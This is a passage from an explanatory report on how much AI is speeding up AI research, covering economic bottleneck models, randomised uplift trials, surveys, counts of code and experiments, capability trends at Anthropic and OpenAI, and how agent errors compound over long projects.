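Even runaway progress would still need people in these models. AI never takes over quite every task in Tadepalli's model, but progress can still keep accelerating with a constant number of researchers and a constant stock of chips, and it does so in 49% of the simulations. The share of tasks AI can do and the amount of research it gets out of each chip both have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which surveys this literature, cites a similar result from Davidson and colleagues' model, where explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads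 quickly enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in human labour. But constant human labour still includes some researchers, and in Tadepalli's model research would stop if they all left, even in the middle of the explosion.

A lab could also dismiss all its researchers without speeding up progress at all. In Jones's example, this would happen if machines that are only just good enough to be worth using took over every remaining task at the same poor value for money.

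Jones also asks what it would take to make progress ten times faster. With θ at −1, AI would have to take over at least roughly half of the tasks people do now. If it took over fewer, even infinite intelligence would not be enough. If AI took over 60% of the tasks, research machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are today. At 80%, they would have to become only about 10 times as productive. Automating more tasks therefore matters more than having AI excel at a few. But a lab could achieve this tenfold gain while people still did 20% or even 40% of their present tasks, and it would need people for every task that AI could not do.

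### Waiting for compute

Jones expects superintelligence to speed up progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and much less in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development. AI research, which involves both programming and experiments, lies somewhere in between.

Suppose an experiment takes ten days, with six days of staff work and four days of training on the chips. If AI does nine-tenths of the staff work in negligible time, the staff work falls from 6 days to 0.6. The experiment still takes 4.6 days, so the uplift is only 2.2. The team could try to run more experiments side by side, but if its chips are already busy, the extra ones have to wait.

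The wait for chips also reduces the loss when people leave. If AI did the last part of the staff work at 5% of human speed, an experiment would take 16 days and the company would lose 71% of its output, rather than the 95% it would lose without the wait. Parity would still come at 10% of human speed, because people alone and AI alone would wait the same four days. So a shortage of compute can make uplift look small without making people harder to replace.

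That assumes AI uses the chips as well as people would. Poor choices of experiment delay research more when chips are scarce. If AI chose poorly and had to run twenty experiments to learn what a researcher would learn from one, the training alone would take 80 days and the loss would be about 94%.

The effect of faster labour on progress depends on whether labour can make up for a lack of compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company divides its money efficiently, increasing an input by 1% raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, 1% more labour would yield about 0.33% more research effort. The effect of larger increases depends on σ, which here measures how easily labour can replace compute, not how easily one research task can replace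 another. The table shows how research effort would change if labour became more plentiful while compute stayed the same.

| How easily labour replaces compute (σ) | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58, easily | 3.2 times the effort | No limit |
| 1, the borderline | 2.2 times | No limit |
| 0.5, with difficulty | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 0, not at all | No gain | No gain |

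Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for staff. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that would suggest they could use one in place of the other.

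On this approach, σ was 2.58, in the top row of the table. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that researchers need to run experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing power got cheaper. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the bottom row. The same data therefore suggest either that a large increase in AI labour would greatly accelerate research or that it would achieve nothing without more chips.

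The data are also thin. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. Whitfill and Wu's method can still work if the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, but they acknowledge that both results could be wrong if the ratio changed much. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

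Eth and Davidson accept in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that limited compute restricts how many experiments can run at once and that training a new model could take months. But better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute needed for a given result, so automated researchers might get round the shortage by continuing to reduce the compute and time their own experiments need. This works best if small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest models, and the company uses each efficiency gain to make those models more powerful, each experiment will take up as large a share of its chips as before.

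Adding labour has limits besides the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress. Some work has to wait for earlier results, and large groups duplicate effort. AI agents would face the same problem, and running them takes some of the chips that experiments use.

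### How researchers could get round the bottlenecks

Bottlenecks matter less if researchers can change what they work on. Suppose researchers divide their time evenly between two lines of research that contribute equally to progress, and either line can substitute for the other. AI makes one line 30 times faster and is useless for the other. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/30), or 1.9, assuming researchers do as much of the slow line as before. If they all moved to the fast line, progress could be up to 30 times as fast. The gain would be smaller in practice, because they would use up the best ideas on that line sooner.

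This is a serious objection to reading Amdahl's law as a forecast. Switching to the fast line can also make people easier to replace. If AI could pursue that line without help, the company could keep making progress without its researchers, even if AI were still useless for half of what they used to do. AI does not have to match people at every task if some tasks are no longer necessary. But if the fast line still needs a person for one hour in thirty, for work AI cannot do, the researchers are as indispensable as they were before they switched.

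Cheap labour also makes it worth doing things that nobody would have paid a person to do. Agents could check every experiment for bugs before it uses any chips, monitor every run overnight and analyse each result in several ways. Whitfill and Wu similarly explain that labour could replace compute because a company with better ideas and more careful designs needs fewer expensive experiments. Amdahl's law doesn't include these gains because it covers only the time saved on existing tasks.

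The gains from a speed-up are probably smaller than the amount of extra work suggests, since most of that work was not worth a researcher's time before. Somebody also has to choose the new projects and judge their results. If only people can do that well, each new project gives them more to do, and they become the bottleneck again.

The most ambitious argument for large gains comes from a thought experiment. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of compute:

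| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | Nobody above today's median | As at a leading company | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it builds AI researchers that match the best people and work 50 times faster. SlowCorp has as much compute as NormalCorp, but most people would expect it to achieve much less. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most about a tenth of a year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress by at least about 10 times. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little from its AI researchers has to explain why SlowCorp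 would fall so far behind NormalCorp.

One explanation is that companies already balance labour and compute sensibly. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help without more land. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's balance is special. The compute available to researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve or so years before they wrote, and research kept advancing throughout. Companies also haven't chosen how fast their staff think, since they can't hire someone who thinks 50 times faster at any salary. Aliens whose researchers work 50 times more slowly than ours could make the same argument about limited compute, and they would be wrong if our faster researchers really do achieve much more.

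The reply about compute is weaker than it looks. Researchers had years to adapt their methods to each increase in computing power. The growth in compute also shows what happens when labour is the scarcer input, whereas at AutomatedCorp compute would be scarcer. However, AutomatedCorp's researchers would have 50 working years to find methods that use fewer chips. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that compute will keep the gains small, but the figures of 10 and 20 are guesses.

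The AutomatedCorp thought experiment also leaves open when people stop being necessary. It assumes that the company's AIs match the best human researchers from the start, so the company can already do without people. The thought experiment is about how fast research would go from then on. A company could reach an uplift of 10 much earlier, while its AIs still had weaknesses that only people could make up for.

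### Picking the low apples

In all these calculations, AI that speeds up research keeps doing so. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a different pattern. Possible improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, given time, while agents pick faster but reach only the low ones. The model gives the share of apples left on the tree:

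Apples left = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, h is spending on people multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and a is the same product for agents. Spending on agents shrinks only the first part, the low apples, so the other 1 − λ of the apples stay on the tree until people pick them, however much a company spends on agents.

For example, suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find those ten times as fast as people for the same money. With made-up budgets, the shares picked would be:

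| Budget | People only | Agents only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 38% | 38% |
| $500,000 | 39% | 60% | 65% |
| $1 million | 63% | 60% | 79% |
| $2 million | 86% | 60% | 92% |

With $100,000 the company should not hire anyone, so a short trial at that budget would suggest that people had become unnecessary. By $500,000 the agents have picked almost everything they can reach, so doubling their budget adds almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first $260,000 on agents and the rest on people. Cunningham and Shetty point out that even when one agent is as good as one person, a second agent adds less than a second person would.

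A new generation of more capable agents would bring another burst of progress, followed by another slowdown. In practice these bursts would blur together, because companies release new AI models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. This model of progress leaves out those opportunities and the help that agents give to people, so it covers only part of what AI contributes.

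Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts". Suppose a training method has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part needed no compute at all, the total compute would only halve. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of time. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast.

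The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, offers some evidence for the apple-picking pattern. In just under two years, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 90 seconds. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty examined in early 2026 saved about 1% each, using standard tricks such as replacing slow loops with faster library code.

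METR (2026) tested the idea more directly in July by running agents on a record-holding version of the code from March. Interviews with two prolific competitors suggested that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,400. METR then looked for the budget above which people would achieve more than agents for the same money. It ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but at larger budgets they achieved less than people would have for the same money.

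The exact figures are uncertain because the human cost is a rough estimate and METR thinks its agents wasted money on unnecessary experiments. Stronger models have also come out since. METR compared agents working alone with people working alone, so its results do not show how much people and agents could achieve together. The results do fit the pattern of agents that start quickly and then stall.

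The apple-picking argument leaves open the possibility that people will become unnecessary. If the agents' discoveries let the next generation reach higher, and there are enough apples just above the present limit, each generation could make a larger improvement than the one before without human help. Cunningham and Shetty say this depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered, which nobody knows. A practical sign of this would be agents no longer falling behind people as budgets grew. METR writes that if this held across all of AI research, it would satisfy many definitions of automated research, including Cotra's parity.

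## Measuring how much AI speeds researchers up

Measuring uplift directly would require the same researcher to do the same week's work twice, once with AI and once without. Nobody can do that, so every method estimates half of the comparison. Randomised trials compare tasks done with AI to similar tasks done without it. Survey respondents imagine working without AI, and counts of code or experiments compare this year's output with an earlier year's. The trials have the strongest design, but most of their participants were open-source software developers. Inside AI companies, where uplift matters most for this question, nearly all the evidence comes from surveys and counts.

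### Trials that allow AI at random

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects. The developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it, so the tasks with and without AI should have been about equally hard. The developers recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

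The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than those of late 2026 and inexperience with AI tools probably caused some of it. The gap between belief and measurement still matters, because skilled people who had just finished the work thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, covering more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial as an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps. The table converts the results of both trials into uplift, which is the time tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it.

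| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably helping the developers more than these figures indicate, because many people refused to work without it. Some would not join a study that required them to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50% told METR (2026) that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

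Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 9 hours and the other four to 2 hours:

- For all ten tasks, the uplift is 100 ÷ 62 = 1.6.
- If the developer keeps the four easiest tasks for AI out of the trial, the uplift is 60 ÷ 54 = 1.1.

Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens only after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. The same error arises when the people who gain most from AI decline to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

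Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR judged these problems less severe than the refusals. It also noted that refusals seemed to affect only a minority of people and tasks, which limits how far off the estimates could be for this group. But the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble researchers at an AI company.

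This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI improves, because participants lose more by working without it. One alternative METR proposed was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design from November. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

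In this design, participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back tasks. They all work towards the same measurable goal, so they can't make their output look larger by doing easier or less useful work. However, the pilot compares two models and has no group without AI. Compared with working without AI, Fable 5 would make people 3.6 times as fast at this task if Opus 4.6 already made them twice as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made no difference.

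The task also suits AI unusually well. Anthropic gives each new model the similar job of making code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast without help, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A large gain on this task therefore does not necessarily mean a large gain in choosing experiments or interpreting results.

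### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys can reach people who would never agree to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, including how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The medians for these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

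The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR's own example is an academic who starts making small websites. Suppose the academic works a 40-hour week and spends 36 hours on ordinary research and 4 hours on a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI:

- **Speed:** the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the uplift is 156 ÷ 40 = 3.9.
- **Value:** if the website is worth as much as 8 hours of ordinary research, the week is worth 36 + 8 = 44 hours, so the uplift is 44 ÷ 40 = 1.1.

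Without AI, the academic would have spent those 4 hours on research and never built the website, so the other 116 hours were not time saved.

Such extra work can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic got a more reliable system, but it did not save four years of an engineer's time, because it would not have assigned anyone to the job. The uplift depends on what that reliability was worth, which is much harder to estimate than the hours of work.

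Asking about value avoids this error only if people can judge value, and there is reason to doubt they can. Seven respondents gave a factor of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may also have overreacted to it, or done work that AI helps with less.

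The sample was not representative either. METR found many participants through GitHub, academic directories and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People who finish a long survey about AI may be unusually interested in the subject. Still, the answers were fairly consistent with one another. The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. The salary figure is weak support for a gain of 2, because METR had to estimate the salaries and employers get most of the benefit.

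In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should have left out work they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic finds the median answer plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about the wording.

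Earlier and later answers from Anthropic suggest a steep rise, but they do not form a proper trend, because the company asked different people in different ways and fewer than 20 answered the earlier survey. That survey, in the safety report for Claude Opus 4.5, gave a median of 2 and a mean of more than 3 among heavy users, and wunan discussed it on the forum LessWrong. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff were informally giving figures of about 12 by November 2026. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The problems included the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and the difficulty of answering them accurately. That difficulty also applies to the poll of 130, although its sample was larger.

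The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how large a correction might be. Developers in the trial believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, their median of 4 would fall to about 2.7, and the median of 2 in METR's survey would fall to about 1.3. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from people with another year's experience and much better tools, so these figures only show that a modest misjudgement would make a large difference.

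### Estimating the work in a day's code

Epoch AI measured finished work, which is harder to exaggerate than a feeling of being productive. It examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code behind OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models read each change and estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for each contributor on each day they contributed.

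In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, which no engineer could have done unaided in a day. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only about two days out of 101. The share of around 1% in the second half of 2025 is a better baseline for the later rise because it is based on a thousand days of data.

This is good evidence that the best days have changed. It is weaker evidence about ordinary days, since about three-quarters of days in the second quarter of 2026 still contained less than 12 hours of estimated work. The contributors also build a coding agent for a living, so they probably use one more skilfully than most engineers.

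Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved because, without AI, the contributors would have built less or built it differently, just as the academic would have gone without a website. The judges also disagreed about the hours, and for the median change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. They agreed much more on which changes took more work, so the estimated rise over time is more reliable than the estimated hours for any one day.

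### Counting code and experiments

Lines of code can be counted without judges. Anthropic's code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose quickly. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In its October filing to go public, the company reported a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

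Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise might mean for research. Kwa (2026) treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning and interpreting experiments. In the simplest version, the formula is:

Uplift = M^β

If AI helps only with coding, the uplift is M^β, where M is how many times as much code the researcher writes with AI and β is the share of their time that coding took before AI. For example, if coding took half their time and they now write eight times as much code, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

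Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily more code can make up for less of other work. If it can't easily do so, researchers soon have more code than they can use and shift their time to other tasks. They would then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so even a modest gain in coding speed produces eight times as much code.

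That stability is a coincidence of using an 8-fold increase in code. With a 45-fold increase, the simplest version of the same equations gives an uplift of 6.7, but the result falls to 3.7 if the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 0.5 and rises to 12 if it is 2. We can therefore infer less about uplift from the much larger increase in code than from the smaller one.

All of these calculations assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024. Suppose a researcher used to write 1,000 lines a week and now writes 8,000:

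- AI uses twice as many lines for the same function, so the 8,000 lines do the work of 4,000 old ones.
- Half of that code is for dashboards and other extras worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, so its total value is 2,000 + 200 = 2,200 old lines.
- Useful code has therefore grown 2.2-fold. If coding was half the job, the uplift is 2.2^0.5, or about 1.5.

Counting volume as value would turn an uplift of 1.5 into a factor of 8. Kwa has some evidence about the first of these corrections from the 2025 trial, where ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use it. Kwa takes a middle figure of 1.8, assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, and estimates an uplift of about 2 at Anthropic.

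But longer code probably can't account for most of the increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It then more than tripled within two quarters, and Kwa sees no sign that the newer models write much longer code for the same job. Extra software, such as the dashboards, is harder to rule out as a cause. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built many things they would never have written by hand, including a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. People may also write more code than is useful because they enjoy working with agents.

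Kwa's best estimate is that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5 in mid-2026. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The true figure would be higher if AI also helped with work other than coding. An uplift of 1.3 on that work would raise the simplest estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

The gap between code and useful results may be wider outside AI companies. DeepTech's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) reports on an MIT study of 100,000 developers in which the amount of code rose about 17-fold but the amount of software grew only about 30%.

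Counting experiments measures research progress more closely than counting code does, because researchers run experiments to find things out. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's use of Codex rose over the same period, but so did its supply of chips, and a researcher with twice the chips could run twice as many experiments without any help from AI. Agents might also make experiments so easy to start that researchers run more of them that aren't worth the compute.

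### Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

If AI makes researchers much faster, better models should arrive sooner. Measuring the pace of progress avoids the problems with dashboards and websites, since useless work does not improve a model. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model.

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in results from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of one in three of four measures: the index, time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. Scores for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

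Progress sped up, but much of the change seems to have come with reasoning models, which arrived in 2024. That was before Anthropic launched its coding agent, so AI assistance is unlikely to explain most of the acceleration.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, set by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is a little over four months' progress. Fable 5.2 was above the earlier trend, but one or two models are too few to establish whether the trend has changed, let alone why.

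#### Separating AI's help from extra compute

A model can improve because its developers found better methods or because they used more chips, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two. In Anthropic's example, where compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, an 81-fold gain is twice the normal pace. The company could achieve that in either of these ways:

- **More compute:** 27 times the compute × 3 times the efficiency = 81.
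- **Better algorithms:** 3 times the compute × 27 times the efficiency = 81.

In the first case, researchers may not have become any faster. Even in the second, they might have found the better algorithms because they had more chips for experiments. Kwa estimates that tripling compute every year multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 a year, without any uplift from AI.

Steady growth in compute can't explain a change in the pace of progress, though. If compute had always tripled each year, the old trend would already include its contribution. Finding out whether AI has sped up progress therefore requires checking whether compute has also started to grow faster, and companies keep most of the necessary figures secret.

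METR could check this at Anthropic for an assessment published in November, when its staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace.

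Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its scores may depend less on training aimed at benchmarks than its competitors' scores do. The tests are also becoming less informative, because the best models already get most of the answers right.

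Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes another objection, that the scores of Anthropic's public models, taken alone, could reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this out, since adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Readers can't fully test that argument because parts of METR's report are redacted.

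Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the document, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks they have, and adds that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

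#### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Researchers improve algorithms, but larger training runs also contribute to progress and have not grown any faster than before. Algorithms must therefore be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as they were.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the gain, which is 4 to 9 times.
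3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift just to keep up the new pace. After several months, Cotra's guess is about 10.

That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement is weak evidence because the survey answers are unreliable and each step adds uncertainty. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt to calculate that an uplift of only about 3.5 would double the speed of research. Cotra's figure is higher mainly because Kwa's calculation leaves out the contribution of larger training runs and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

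The uplift estimate also depends heavily on how much the pace has changed. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic's models, which implies an uplift of about 3.2 under Greenblatt's formula. With all developers included, it found a 1.4-fold acceleration, which implies an uplift of about 1.8. METR guesses that a fifth of the acceleration has nothing to do with AI, in which case both uplift figures should be lower.

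### The likely uplift for different groups

The trial results are consistent with an uplift between 1 and 1.6 for experienced open-source developers in late 2025. The true figure was probably in the upper part of that range, or above it for the heavy users who refused to take part.

The only 2026 figures for technical workers in general are self-reported. In METR's survey, workers estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Correcting for an error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would lower that to about 1 to 1.3. A range of 1 to 2 for early 2026 covers both estimates. Tools have improved since then, so the figure for late 2026 is likely to be higher, but the fixed-task pilot is too narrow to show by how much.

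Researchers at Anthropic very probably gain more, because they had early access to the strongest models and few limits on using them. Three imperfect methods put their uplift at about 2 to 4 in mid-2026: Kwa's calculation from the amount of code, the March poll, and the same poll corrected for overconfidence. By the autumn, anything from 2 to 10 was possible. The lower end fits a modest change in the pace of progress, while the upper end requires that the pace truly doubled and that most of Cotra's assumptions hold.

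OpenAI's researchers may have sped up about as much as Anthropic's, since they also use agents heavily, but OpenAI's published counts of code and experiments can't be turned into a comparable estimate. None of the estimates for Anthropic comes from a trial in which researchers did some of their work without AI.

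## Checking reliability on long pieces of research

The people in these uplift estimates give agents work and also notice when an agent has gone wrong. In May 2026, Claude completed 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic without needing a correction, up from 26% six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged the results. An engineer who hands over ten such tasks can expect seven or eight to come back finished and can fix the rest. But if each task builds on the one before and nobody is there to fix mistakes, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.76^10, or about 6%.

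### How errors add up

Suppose a research project takes 100 steps, and any mistake left in place ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time makes one mistake per project on average, which a supervisor could easily put up with. Without a supervisor, the chance of getting through the project is:

0.99^100 = 0.37

Now suppose the agent finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a mistake behind, and the chance rises to:

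0.999^100 = 0.90

An agent that catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many but never checks its work. Catching mistakes can therefore matter as much as making fewer of them, especially on longer projects.

| Steps right first time | Mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
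| 99.9% | None | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because many mistakes are harmless or cause an obvious crash. The dangerous mistakes produce a believable but wrong result. In the example of training a model on realistic bugs, an agent might accidentally copy some of the test bugs into the training exercises. The new model would then score higher because it had already seen the answers. Even if the agent did every later step perfectly, the company would waste a large training run on a false result. A researcher who found the gain suspiciously large might discover the overlap in an afternoon.

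The figures are also too optimistic because they are calculated as if an agent were equally good at finding every kind of mistake. An agent that misunderstood the task will probably still misunderstand it when it checks the work. If half its mistakes are of this kind and it never finds them, then repairing 90% of the rest repairs only 45% of all its mistakes. Its chance of getting through 100 steps falls from 90% to 58%.

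Mistakes also spread to work that builds on them. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

### What a time horizon measures

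Nobody can count the steps in a real project or the mistakes in each one, so METR measures reliability with time horizons. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced them, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they work:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time that successful attempts took.
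2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

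In 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The latest results are from November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

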